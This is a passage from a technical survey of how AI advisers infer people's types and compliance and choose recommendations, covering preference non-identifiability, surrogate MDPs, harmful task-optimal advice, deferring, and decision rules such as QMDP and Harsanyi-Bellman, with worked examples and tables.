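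In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026) study how much privacy protection worsens recommendations in a simpler setting. They pool everybody's records and learn the single recommendation with the lowest expected loss, without distinguishing types of people. Their example is a driver-assistance system that recommends one of five accelerations, from −1 to 1 m/s². If drivers always complied, 0.5 would be best. In the synthetic data, however, only 45% comply, and 38.5% of those who hear "0.5" brake at −1 instead. Recommending 0 gives a lower expected loss (0.92 against 1.02), which the system can learn only from records of what drivers did.

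The database protects those records by adding random noise to each action before releasing it, and the learning algorithm corrects for the noise on average. Differential privacy measures the protection with a number ε. Changing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

| Noise (standard deviation, m/s²) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
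|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss ε | 15.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When the noise level rose above 0.70, the quality of the learned recommendation dropped sharply while privacy improved only a little. The main comparison, in which learning from records beat a recommendation that ignored compliance, used a noise level of 0.60. An ε of 15.6 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of nearly 6 million, which is hardly any privacy protection. The simulation also had 3.2 million records for each of the five recommendations, far more than most advisers could collect.

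Rough prior knowledge can replace some of the private data. Ma and colleagues show that, given that at least 90% of drivers comply, the system can rule out every candidate acceleration except 0.5 without accessing the records. Three candidates remain if the known minimum is 80%, four if it is 65%, and all five if it is 45%.

The guarantee covers one record at a time, so it is weaker for somebody who contributed many. Estimating a prior over types requires data from exactly those people, so the privacy loss would probably be greater than these figures suggest.

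### What behaviour cannot show

More data helps only if the types predict different behaviour. In the small task they do, because the assistant knows the rewards and only α is uncertain. But if the assistant doesn't know what the person wants and sees them end the task with L every time, the behaviour has several possible explanations. They may want points but doubt that they can find the right move in the second state, in which case advice to play R twice would help them. Or they may just want to finish quickly and have no use for the advice. They could even want to lose points and mistakenly choose actions that work against that goal, which is absurd but fits the behaviour.

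Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. The proof assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help.

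Some ambiguity about goals is harmless. In De Peuter and Kaski's formula, doubling all the person's values and halving β₁ and β₂ changes neither the person's responses nor the ranking of outcomes. Confusing a goal with a bias is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour would give the system at least half the worst possible shortfall. This bound applies to a system that acts by itself, whereas a person who can refuse advice has some protection.

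Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the simplest explanations are useless. For example, one can explain any behaviour by assuming that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script, or that they are perfectly rational and their only goal is to do exactly what they do. Both explanations are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of human goals and biases is much longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

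The Bayesian update therefore can't change some parts of the prior. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, their relative probability never changes. The likelihood ratio is 1 after every response, as it was when the assistant advised L, but now no other advice will change it. Responses to advice are behaviour too, so the theorem covers them. A person who wanted points would probably accept a clear explanation of why R is better, and one who wanted to finish would refuse, but inferring what a person wants from their response assumes that people accept advice they can see is good for them.

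The problem also appears in less contrived cases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention, who may fail to notice a patch of ice. A model that assumes unlimited attention might account for their routes by adding a bonus for driving over ice. An assistant relying on that model might then direct them towards the ice when it should warn them about it. A good fit to the behaviour doesn't show that the model is right, because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, a standard model of noisy but rational choice can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The person's beliefs are no easier to recover, since behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025).

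### Assumptions that make inference possible

A designer has to make assumptions about whatever a person's behaviour doesn't settle. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions "normative" and think that people share many of them, since we often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The response formulas in the previous section contain such assumptions. Under De Peuter and Kaski's softmax, for instance, people are more likely to choose what they value more, which rules out a person who is more likely to choose what they value less.

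If the designer can assume how people plan, varied observations become useful again. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that, when actions have sufficiently different effects across several environments, an observer's inferences from those environments carry over to new ones, even if the exact reward function remains uncertain. But nobody has a full list of human biases, and a wrong assumption can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an AI system acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that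 the student can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a person who maximizes a reward still looks the same as one who minimizes its opposite. They then also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can study their biases there. With either added assumption, the impossibility result no longer obviously applies.

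In simulations with artificial agents, learning the planner could recover goals better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the learned planner was a neural network that only approximated good planning, and its errors outweighed the benefit of its flexibility, so an exact model with a slightly wrong bias did better. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in known ones. Better networks since 2019 may have reduced these errors, but they do not remove the need for assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still concludes that methods using behaviour alone need strong assumptions about how goals turn into actions.

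The most practical option for an adviser may be to start with tasks where the person's goal is known. The assistant could watch the architect work on a few exercises with a stated brief, learn what kinds of mistake she tends to make, and account for them when it infers her goals in her own project. This method assumes that she makes the same kinds of mistake in both, which Shah and colleagues consider reasonable for variations of one task but doubtful for different tasks, where people may rely on different rules of thumb. It also assumes that she doesn't improve in the meantime. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier methods for inferring goals from biased behaviour all treat the person's policy as fixed, which is an awkward assumption if the advice is meant to improve her decisions.

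## The value of advice when the type is known

If the assistant already knows the person's type, it only has to work out which advice leads to the best result for that person.

### Advice as the action in an MDP

A known type turns advising into an ordinary planning problem, because the assistant then knows how likely each response is. For a person who accepts advice with probability α and otherwise follows their own policy πᵤ, the transition probabilities are

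T(s′ | s, â; θ) = α · T(s′ | s, â) + (1 − α) · Σₐ πᵤ(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

The rewards change in the same way, where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s:

r(s, â; θ) = α · r(s, â) + (1 − α) · Σₐ πᵤ(a | s) · r(s, a)

With these replacements, the task becomes a new MDP whose actions are pieces of advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call it a "surrogate MDP". The Q-values of the best advising policy satisfy the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a choice now in terms of the values of the choices that follow:

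Q(s, â; θ) = r(s, â; θ) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, â; θ) · max_â′ Q(s′, â′; θ)

For a short task, the assistant can solve this equation by working backwards from the end. For a longer one, it can use value iteration, which starts with every value at zero and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. When γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Linear programming also works. These are the standard methods for any MDP, and planning advice with them is about as hard as planning the task itself. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice needs neither memory nor randomness, so the assistant can give the same advice whenever the person is in the same state.

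The method requires that the person's response depend only on the current state and the advice. If the response also depends on something earlier, such as how many suggestions the person has already heard, the state has to include that too, which can make the problem much harder. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider a person who follows advice in at most k states, whichever ones make the outcome worst. They prove that even closely estimating the outcome of a given set of recommendations for this person is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known and probably none exists.

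### Why the best plan can be bad advice

In the second state of the small task, a person who accepts the advice to play R gets 1 point, and one who ignores it chooses at random and gets 0 on average. Advice to play R is therefore worth α and advice to play L is worth −α, so the assistant should recommend R there to anyone who might listen.

At the start, a person who hears "play R" either accepts and reaches the second state, which is worth α with further advice, or plays L and gets 0.5:

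Q(start, R; α) = α · α + (1 − α) · 0.5 = (1 − α)/2 + α²

Advice to play L is worth 0.5 whatever α is.

| Person | α | Value of advising R at the start | Value of advising L at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sceptic | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Accepts half the time | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Follower | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Accepts all advice | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

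Task-optimal advice recommends the action that would be best if the person were certain to follow all advice, which here means R both times. Type-optimal advice has the highest Q-value for the person's actual type. For the sceptic, the type-optimal advice at the start is "play L". Advising R is better than advising L only if α² > α/2, so task-optimal advice leaves anyone with α between 0 and 0.5 worse off than no advice. Dieckow and Murena designed the task to show this.

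The harm comes from following the advice once and then ignoring it, so someone who never listens loses nothing. One sceptic in five follows the advice into the second state, where they need help, and most of them then ignore it. The most vulnerable person has α = 0.25 and expects 0.4375 points.

A loss of 0.06 points is minor, but the same structure can produce much larger losses. Suppose the wrong move in the second state loses 21 points instead of 1. Playing R twice is still the best plan, but a random choice in the second state now averages −10. Even the follower, who accepts nine suggestions in ten, would average −0.04 points with task-optimal advice, compared with 0.5 without advice. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, the harm grows without bound as the penalty increases.

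Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove this general result with a different example. In one reading, a doctor can try a new treatment with a one-off benefit of 0.1 points. If the doctor makes the right choice afterwards, the patient does as well as under the usual treatment, gaining 1 point in every later period. But the doctor isn't used to the new treatment and, left alone, makes a choice that means the patient loses 1 point per period instead. With a discount factor of 0.5, recommending the new treatment lowers the expected result for any doctor who sometimes accepts advice but does so less than 95% of the time. This threshold approaches 100% as the discount factor approaches 1.

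So for any imperfect level of acceptance, there is some task in which task-optimal advice does great harm. But in any given task, task-optimal advice is the best advice for everybody whose α is close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found in two simulated problems that how close α must be depends on the task and on what the person does unaided. In one, somebody decides when to repair a machine that is wearing out. In the other, a doctor chooses drug doses for a patient whose health may worsen, balancing survival against invasive treatment.

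| Task | What the person does unaided | Lowest α at which task-optimal advice is still best | Largest loss from task-optimal advice, compared with type-optimal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine repair | Never repairs | 0.88 | 13.34% |
| Drug doses | Always gives a low dose | 0.82 | 6.52% |
| Drug doses | Always gives a medium dose | 0.51 | 0.97% |
| Drug doses | Always gives a high dose | 0.20 | Almost 0% |

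The person's habits matter as much as their willingness to listen. If two doctors both have α = 0.6, the assistant can give task-optimal advice to the one who always prescribes medium doses but should adjust it for the one who always prescribes low doses. The best plan gives high doses to the sicker patients, so a habit of low doses is most dangerous for them. The percentages come from simplified models and are a poor guide to real clinics or factories, but they show that ignoring acceptance can do almost no harm in one case and a lot in another.

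### Why later decisions matter

It may seem odd that α changes the best advice at all. If an action is good, then surely recommending it is good even if the person often refuses. This is correct for a single decision. Let q(s, a) be the value of taking action a now, with the best advice for this person afterwards. Then

Q(s, â; θ) = α · q(s, â) + (1 − α) · Σₐ πᵤ(a | s) · q(s, a)

Only the first term depends on the advice. As long as α is above 0 and the same for all advice, the assistant should recommend the action with the highest q. The acceptance probability affects this choice only through q, because it determines how well the person will handle later steps. At the start of the small task, q for playing R is 0.9 for the follower and 0.2 for the sceptic, while q for playing L is 0.5 for both.

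If each decision has no effect on the next, the value of what follows is the same whichever action the person takes now. That value still depends on α, but it adds the same amount to every q, so α doesn't change the ranking of the actions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of a doctor whose patients arrive independently for treatment. The doctor should get the same recommendations however often he or she follows them. The problem of harmful task-optimal advice therefore arises mainly in long projects, where accepting a suggestion puts the person in a situation they would not have reached alone.

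Long tasks also have an exception when a person's own policy already achieves the best possible value from some state onwards. Recommending what they would do anyway is then optimal in that state for every α.

### What knowing the type guarantees

Dieckow and Murena state a lemma that rules out harm when the advice is type-optimal. In every state,

V*(s) ≥ V(s with type-optimal advice) ≥ V(s unaided)

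where V is the expected total reward from state s onwards and V* is its highest possible value in the original task. The upper limit holds because a person with an adviser is still following some policy in the original task, and no policy does better than the best one.

Dieckow and Murena omit the proof, but the lower limit follows from a short argument. A cautious assistant could always recommend the action that would be best if the person received no further help. On average, a person who accepts this advice does at least as well as they would have alone, and one who rejects it acts as they would have anyway. The cautious advice therefore never does harm on average, and type-optimal advice is at least as good.

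In the small task, the cautious assistant recommends L at the start, because the second state is worth 0 to somebody who has to choose there alone. Everybody then gets 0.5, including the follower, who could have expected 0.86. This assistant can avoid harming people without knowing α, as long as it knows what they do unaided. If it also knows α, it can recommend steps that pay off only if the person accepts later advice.

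The lemma assumes that the assistant knows the type exactly. Mistakes about the person can remove the guarantee.

Dieckow and Murena compared no help, task-optimal advice and type-optimal advice for their simulated grid-walkers, using 20 random preference maps. The walkers earn 1 point for reaching the target and lose 0.01 points per step. Type-optimal advice gave higher average rewards than task-optimal advice, with less variation, and the difference was largest at low acceptance probabilities. Type-optimal advice could not do worse on average, because it is by definition the best advice for a person whose parameters the assistant knows. But the experiment shows that its advantage can be substantial even in a task that was not designed to produce one.

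Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that, with type-optimal advice, the expected result never gets worse as α rises. An assistant advising someone with α = 0.8 can reproduce the results it would get at α = 0.4 by giving the advice it would give at α = 0.4 half the time and otherwise recommending what the person would have done anyway. The best advice for the more receptive person must do at least as well.

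Their conclusion that increasing people's adherence always helps is true only if the assistant adjusts its advice to the new level. If the assistant always recommends R in the small task, persuading somebody to accept 25% of its advice instead of 10% lowers their expected reward from 0.46 to 0.4375. An organisation could therefore worsen its staff's results by training them to trust a tool more without changing what the tool recommends.

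When the advice is not optimal, a person who sometimes ignores it can do better than one who always or never follows it. In a variant of the treatment example, the doctor would never try the new treatment unaided, but the doctor's usual next step after it is the best one available. The algorithm recommends the treatment and then a worse next step. The best outcome requires accepting the first recommendation and rejecting the second, which happens only with partial adherence. This kind of benefit is impossible if either the advice or the person's own policy is optimal for the task.

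### The option to say nothing

At the start of the small task, advising L has the same effect as staying silent, but in the second state any advice changes what a receptive person does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, add a "defer" action that leaves the person to follow their own policy. Because the assistant can defer at every step, its best policy for a person of known type guarantees that they do no worse than they would unaided, even if they respond to advice by doing the opposite.

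Chen and colleagues define adherence as the total probability p that the person plays the advised action, including cases where they would have played it anyway. In the accept-or-fall-back formula, this total is α + (1 − α) · πᵤ(â | s), or 0.95 for a follower who hears "play R" in the second state. Chen and colleagues' definition also allows p to be lower than the person's unaided probability, which the formula does not. If p were 0.2 in the second state, advice to play R would reduce the chance of R from 0.5 to 0.2, and silence would be better.

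Chen and colleagues also prove that the best achievable value never falls when p rises, but the proof assumes that advice never makes the advised action less likely. Without this assumption, the value can fall. If a person always does the opposite of what they are told (p = 0), the assistant can easily help them in the second state by saying "play L", which leads them to play R. If p rose to 0.5 for both actions, they would choose at random whatever the assistant said.

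So far, unnecessary advice has carried no penalty. In practice, constant suggestions are annoying, so Chen and colleagues penalize each piece of advice by subtracting β from the reward. They prove that if the best policy under this penalty gives advice in some state, then that advice, followed by the best later advice, is worth at least β more than staying silent to the end. A designer can solve the problem for different values of β to see which pieces of advice matter most.

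This condition is necessary but not sufficient. For the follower, advising R at the start is worth 0.86 − 0.5 = 0.36 more than silence. But the plan takes 1.9 pieces of advice on average, one at the start and another in the 90% of cases where the follower reaches the second state. The plan is therefore worth starting only if 0.36 > 1.9β, which means β must be below about 0.19. If β = 0.25, the assistant should say nothing, even though the advice at the start passes Chen and colleagues' test.

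People may struggle to put a number on their annoyance. Chen and colleagues therefore also find the best policy within a budget that people set, such as an average of at most three pieces of advice per game.

They tested the penalty in a simulated game modelled on *Flappy Bird*, where a player steers a bird through a grid to collect stars and avoid walls. The first part of the map has mostly stars, the next mostly walls and the last both. One simulated player always went for nearby stars, and another focused on avoiding walls. With β = 0.3, the assistant said almost nothing to the star-chaser among the stars and gave most of its advice once the walls began. It advised the cautious player mainly in the parts with many stars and rarely among the walls. Both players were equally receptive, so the difference in advice came entirely from what each did badly without it.

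Chen and colleagues' main theorems concern how much experience an assistant needs if it starts without some of this knowledge. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions, and call advice "good" if its value is within ε of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

- If the assistant knows the task and the person's unaided policy but not their adherence, its advice fails to be good in at most H²S²A/ε² episodes. It begins by assuming full adherence and lowers its estimates as people refuse. A comparable general-purpose algorithm has a bound H times larger.
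- If it knows none of these things, about H⁵SA/ε² episodes of exploration are enough to find good advice for every value of β at once. A user can then choose how often they want to hear from it without any further learning.

Both results hold with high probability. They describe how the amount of data needed grows, but the numbers are far too large to be practical forecasts. For the bird game, with about 20 steps, 140 states, 3 actions and ε equal to one star, the smaller bound is more than 23 million episodes. An adviser who meets a new person needs to learn from far fewer interactions, which is a reason to restrict the possibilities to a set of types.

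Some assistants adjust only whether they give advice, not what they advise. Zhu and colleagues' assistant for forgetful people in a maze learns when to give a hint, but when it tells them where to go, it always names the task-optimal action. This would be enough in the small task, where the assistant could say "play R" to the follower and nothing to the sceptic, but not for someone planning a trip who refuses to consider distant museums and first needs a suggestion for a stop in between.

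Silence can also be useful when there is no explicit penalty for making suggestions. In another of Dieckow and Murena's simulations, the person's acceptance probability decayed exponentially, and the assistant, which could choose to suggest nothing, saved its suggestions for critical states. If each suggestion makes the person less likely to accept the next, a trivial suggestion now may lead them to ignore an important one later.

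### When there is only one decision

For a single decision, the assistant doesn't need to plan ahead, and the remaining question is whether the advice is worth the interruption. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, consider experts who make their own judgement first and then hear from an AI system, as radiologists do with some diagnostic tools. Advice that agrees with the expert changes nothing. Advice that contradicts them may correct a mistake, but it takes time and effort to resolve the disagreement. If c is the cost of this effort, the assistant should speak only if

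P(accept) × (expected loss from the expert's decision − expected loss from the advised decision) > c

Wolczynski and colleagues write α for this cost, which has nothing to do with the acceptance probability.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 1, and the assistant estimates that a doctor's diagnosis has a 30% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 70% chance. Switching would reduce the expected loss by 0.4. If giving advice carries a loss of 0.1, the assistant should advise a doctor who has a 50% chance of accepting, because the expected gain is 0.2. It should withhold the same advice from a very confident doctor who has a 20% chance of accepting, because the expected gain is only 0.08. Wolczynski and colleagues propose estimating the chance of acceptance from the expert's confidence in their own judgement and the system's stated confidence in its advice.

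*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) instead used an earlier version of the method, which gave advice only if the predicted chance of acceptance was at least 50%. That rule ignores how much the advice could help. If the expected improvement were 4 because the doctor might be missing a cancer, advice with a 40% chance of acceptance would have an expected gain of 1.6. The earlier rule would withhold this advice, while the later one would give it as long as the penalty for giving advice was below 1.6.

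Even the later rule can go wrong if an assistant applies it separately to each step of a longer task. At the start of the small task, the assistant would compare 0.5 for playing L with 0 for playing R and then choosing alone. It would therefore advise no one, not even the follower, who would gain 0.36 points from advice at both steps.

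## Choosing advice by combining the values across types

An assistant that doesn't know the person's type has a separate set of Q-values for each type, but it can give only one piece of advice at a time. At the start of the small task, the values are:

| | Follower | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Advise R | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Advise L | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best advice is "play R" for the follower and "play L" for the sceptic. There are several rules for choosing between these two pieces of advice. They differ in whether they depend on how likely each type is and how much each type stands to lose.

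### Averaging the values

The most common rule weights each type's value by the current belief and chooses the advice with the highest total:

â = argmax_â Σ_θ b(θ) · Q(s, â; θ)

"Argmax" means the option that maximizes the expression after it. This rule is called QMDP because it uses the Q-values of ordinary MDPs in a problem where part of the state is hidden. The usual reference is Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*.

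If b is the probability that the person is a follower, advising R at the start is worth 0.86b + 0.44(1 − b), or 0.44 + 0.42b. Advising L is worth 0.5, so R is better whenever b is above 1/7. When b is 1/2, R is worth 0.65. If the person then refuses once, b falls to 1/9 and R is worth only 0.487, so the assistant switches to L.

The threshold is far below one half because advising L to a follower loses 0.36 points, six times the 0.06 lost by advising R to a sceptic. The assistant should therefore recommend R unless a sceptic is more than six times as likely as a follower. R is still the better advice if only one new user in five is a follower, with an average value of 0.524.

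An average also requires values on a common scale. The small task meets this condition because the follower and the sceptic want the same points, but types with different goals may not share a scale. Doubling a type's values and halving its β₁ and β₂, which made no difference in De Peuter and Kaski's formula, would double that type's influence on an average. If the designer wrote the follower's rewards on a scale ten times larger, the threshold for recommending R would fall from 1/7 to about 1.6%, and observing behaviour could not reveal the error. Someone therefore has to decide how much a point for one type counts against a point for another.

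### Using the best advice for one type

A simpler rule finds the most probable type and gives the best advice for it:

θ̂ = argmax_θ b(θ), then â = argmax_â Q(s, â; θ̂)

In the small task, the assistant then recommends R only if b is above 1/2, and L and R tie when b is exactly 1/2. If one in five new users is a follower, the assistant recommends L to everyone, which gives up 0.024 points per person in the first round.

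This rule also depends on how the designer divides people into types. Suppose the designer replaces the follower with three near-copies, with α = 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, and gives each a probability of 20%. The sceptic, with the remaining 40%, is now the most probable type, so the assistant recommends L, despite a 60% chance that the person would do much better with R. The average value of R hardly changes. With a thousand types or more, the most probable one may have a probability of only a few per cent, which is a poor basis for advice.

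Thompson sampling draws a type at random from the belief and gives the best advice for that type. The probability of each piece of advice is

P(â) = Σ_θ b(θ) · 1{â is the best advice for θ}

At even odds, the assistant recommends R half the time, which gives the person an average of 0.575 points, compared with 0.65 under the QMDP rule. At a belief of 1/9, it recommends R 11% of the time. These recommendations lower the person's average result by only about 0.0015 points per round, and each gives a follower who refused the first suggestion another chance to accept.

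A closely related rule averages policies instead of values. If π*(â | s; θ) is the type-optimal advising policy for type θ, the average is

π̄(â | s) = Σ_θ b(θ) · π*(â | s; θ)

If the assistant draws its advice from this average, each piece of advice has the same probability as under Thompson sampling. The two methods can differ over several steps. An assistant that samples one type and keeps to it for a while follows a coherent plan, but one that draws again at every step may mix plans. For example, a trip planner that draws at every step might suggest a stop on the way to a distant museum and then a park in the opposite direction.

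Averaging policies can't find compromises, because each policy records only which advice is best and not the size of the gains and losses. Suppose advice A is worth 1 to one type and −1 to another, B is worth the reverse, and C is worth 0.8 to both. If the two types are equally likely, C has an average value of 0.8, while A and B each average 0. But C is not the best advice for either type, so an assistant that averages policies, or samples a type and gives its best advice, never gives C.

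### Ignoring the belief

Two other rules use the set of types but not their probabilities. The worst-case rule chooses the advice whose lowest value is highest:

â = argmax_â min_θ Q(s, â; θ)

The lowest value of R is 0.44 and the lowest value of L is 0.5, so the assistant always recommends L. Both types respond to L in the same way, so the assistant never gets evidence that it is advising a follower.

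The second rule looks at regret, the difference between the value of the advice and the value of the best advice for that type. The assistant chooses the advice with the smallest maximum regret:

â = argmin_â max_θ [max_â′ Q(s, â′; θ) − Q(s, â; θ)]

The largest regret is 0.06 for R, if the person is a sceptic, and 0.36 for L, if the person is a follower. The assistant therefore always recommends R, even to somebody who has refused a hundred times. If it can randomize, recommending R with probability 6/7 makes the expected regret equal for both types and reduces the largest regret to 0.051.

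The regret rule's recommendation does depend on the stakes. If the wrong move in the second state lost 5 points instead of 1, advising R at the start would be worth 0.68 to the follower and 0.12 to the sceptic. The largest regret would then be 0.38 for R and 0.18 for L, so the assistant would recommend L.

The next table shows what each rule recommends in the original task after one refusal (b = 1/9), at even odds and after one acceptance (b = 9/11). The person's average points for the round are in brackets.

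| Rule | b = 1/9 | b = 1/2 | b = 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value (QMDP) | L (0.500) | R (0.650) | R (0.784) |
| Most probable type | L (0.500) | Tie | R (0.784) |
| Thompson sampling, or drawing from the average policy | R 11% of the time (0.499) | R 50% of the time (0.575) | R 82% of the time (0.732) |
| Worst case | L (0.500) | L (0.500) | L (0.500) |
| Smallest maximum regret, without randomizing | R (0.487) | R (0.650) | R (0.784) |

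If the belief is accurate, no rule can beat the average value within a round of this task. The rules that ignore the belief make more sense when the designer has little reason to trust the prior. However, they give an unlikely type as much influence as a likely one, so it matters even more which types are included. Removing types whose probability falls below a cut-off can help. With a cut-off of 2%, starting from even odds, two refusals would remove the follower, and an assistant using the regret rule would switch to L. A cut-off would not help the worst-case rule here, because an assistant using that rule never gives the advice that could rule out the sceptic.

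### Why the QMDP rule is too optimistic

Each Q-value in the average assumes that the assistant will give the best advice for that type from the next step onwards. The assistant can't do this if it still doesn't know the type when it chooses its next advice.

The exact calculation, which Zhu and colleagues use as the basis of Bayes-adaptive planning, includes the belief in the value. In the notation used here, it is

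Q(s, b, â) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Σₐ π(a | s, â; θ) · [r(s, a; θ) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · max_â′ Q(s′, b′, â′)]

where b′ is the belief after the assistant sees the person take action a. The QMDP rule replaces the last term, max_â′ Q(s′, b′, â′), with max_â′ Q(s′, â′; θ). In other words, it lets the assistant choose the next advice separately for each type. This can never be worse than having to choose one piece of advice for all of them, so the QMDP value is always at least as high as the true value.

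The two values are equal within one round of the small task. "Play R" is the best advice in the second state for both types, so knowing the type would not change the assistant's advice there.

In a different version of the task, this optimism can lead to bad advice. Suppose two equally likely people accept all advice, but in the second state one gains 1 point from R and loses 1 from L, while the other gains 1 from L and loses 1 from R. The QMDP rule values advising R at the start at 1 point, because it assumes the assistant will know which person it is advising by the next step. The assistant will actually have to guess, which earns 0 points on average, when recommending L at the start would have guaranteed 0.5. Because both people always accept the advice, their responses never reveal which one the assistant is advising, and it makes the same mistake in every round.

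The QMDP rule also gives the assistant no reason to learn the person's type. It assumes the assistant will know the type after this step whatever it says now, so advice that reveals the type has no extra value. In the repeated small task, the rule values every later round at 0.86b + 0.5(1 − b), regardless of the current advice. If the odds start even and the person refuses R, b falls to 1/9 and this value is 0.54 points per round. But the assistant then recommends L, and because both types comply, b stays at 1/9 and the person gets 0.5 in every round. One follower in ten refuses R the first time and is never advised to take it again, a loss of 0.36 points per round. Whether the assistant should try R again depends on how many rounds remain, and the rule leaves that number out.

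### Other assumptions about later steps

Fern and colleagues knew of this limitation when they chose the QMDP rule as the first of two heuristics for their kitchen assistant. The assistant averages the expected cost of each of its actions over the cook's possible goals and chooses the action with the lowest average. If its belief is spread over many goals, it often does nothing.

They argue that leaving the value of gaining information out of the rule matters little in many tasks. A person pursuing a goal reveals it through their actions, even if the assistant does nothing, so the assistant rarely needs to act just to find out more. For an assistant that can ask questions, they suggest searching a few steps ahead through possible beliefs and applying the rule at the end of each path.

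The argument is convincing for a cook's choice of dish but much less so for how people respond to advice. Without advice, a follower and a sceptic both always play L at the start. Their actions differ only when the assistant recommends something they would not have done otherwise.

Fern and colleagues' second heuristic assumes that the assistant takes one action and then leaves the person alone, which avoids planning a full course of assistance for each goal. The assistant simulates the person's own policy several times from the resulting state, averages the costs for each goal, and weights these averages by its belief about the goals. In the small task, advising R at the start is then worth only (1 − α)/2, which is 0.05 for the follower and 0.40 for the sceptic. The assistant therefore recommends L to both, like the cautious assistant in the previous section, and never leads a follower through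 the two-step plan.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy make a third assumption in their rule for software agents, which they call Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. It combines Harsanyi's types with the Bellman equation. Applied to advice, it becomes

E(s, â) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Σₐ π(a | s, â; θ) · [r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · max_â′ E(s′, â′)]

This resembles the exact calculation, except that the belief b stays fixed throughout. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compute the belief from the actual history and use the imagined future only to predict what each type would do. *E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) uses a simpler version for repeated games, which looks a fixed number of steps ahead and also holds the belief fixed. The agent updates its belief after each real action, but it doesn't account for those future updates when planning.

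This rule treats the person as if chance drew a new type from the belief at every step, whereas the QMDP rule assumes that the assistant will soon know the type. At even odds in the small task, the acceptance probability α averages 0.55, so the rule values advising R at 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.528. The true value is higher, at 0.65, because someone who accepts the first suggestion is probably a follower and so is likely to accept the second. The rule uses the square of the average α where it should use the average of α², and the difference between them is the variance of α across types.

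| Assumption about later steps | Value of advising R at even odds | Recommend R if b is above |
|---|---|---|
| The belief changes with each response (exact for one round) | 0.650 | 1/7 |
| The assistant will know the type (QMDP, Fern and colleagues' first heuristic) | 0.650 | 1/7 |
| The belief stays as it is now (Harsanyi-Bellman) | 0.528 | 3/7 |
| The assistant gives no more advice (Fern and colleagues' second heuristic) | 0.225 | Never |

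An assistant using the Harsanyi-Bellman rule therefore recommends L whenever b is between 1/7 and 3/7, although R is better. If it started with a prior of 1/5 for the follower, it would never recommend R and never learn anything that could change its recommendation. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy argue that their agent becomes optimal once it knows the other agents' types, but that doesn't help when its own choices prevent it from learning those types.

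The approximation can still work well when the other agents keep revealing how they behave. In one of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's simulations, three players gathered food on a grid, and some pieces were too large for one player to collect. The agent using the rule earned more than twice as much per step as three learning algorithms that did not use types, even though none of its types exactly matched the other players.

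If no type can explain the observed behaviour, the belief may be undefined, and an agent using the Harsanyi-Bellman rule then acts at random. To avoid this, Albrecht and colleagues evaluate a set of ready-made policies by a mixture of past and predicted results:

(1 − C) · average past payoff + C · predicted payoff

C is a measure of confidence between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the types have predicted the other player's actions. In 78 repeated games, the mixture could substantially improve on using past payoffs alone if the true type or a similar one was in the set, and otherwise it did about as well. An adviser could use such a mixture to compare "always recommend R" with "always recommend L". However, the confidence measure is flawed because it always gives full confidence to a type that assigns every action the same probability, even though such a type predicts nothing useful.

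### Values against policies in practice

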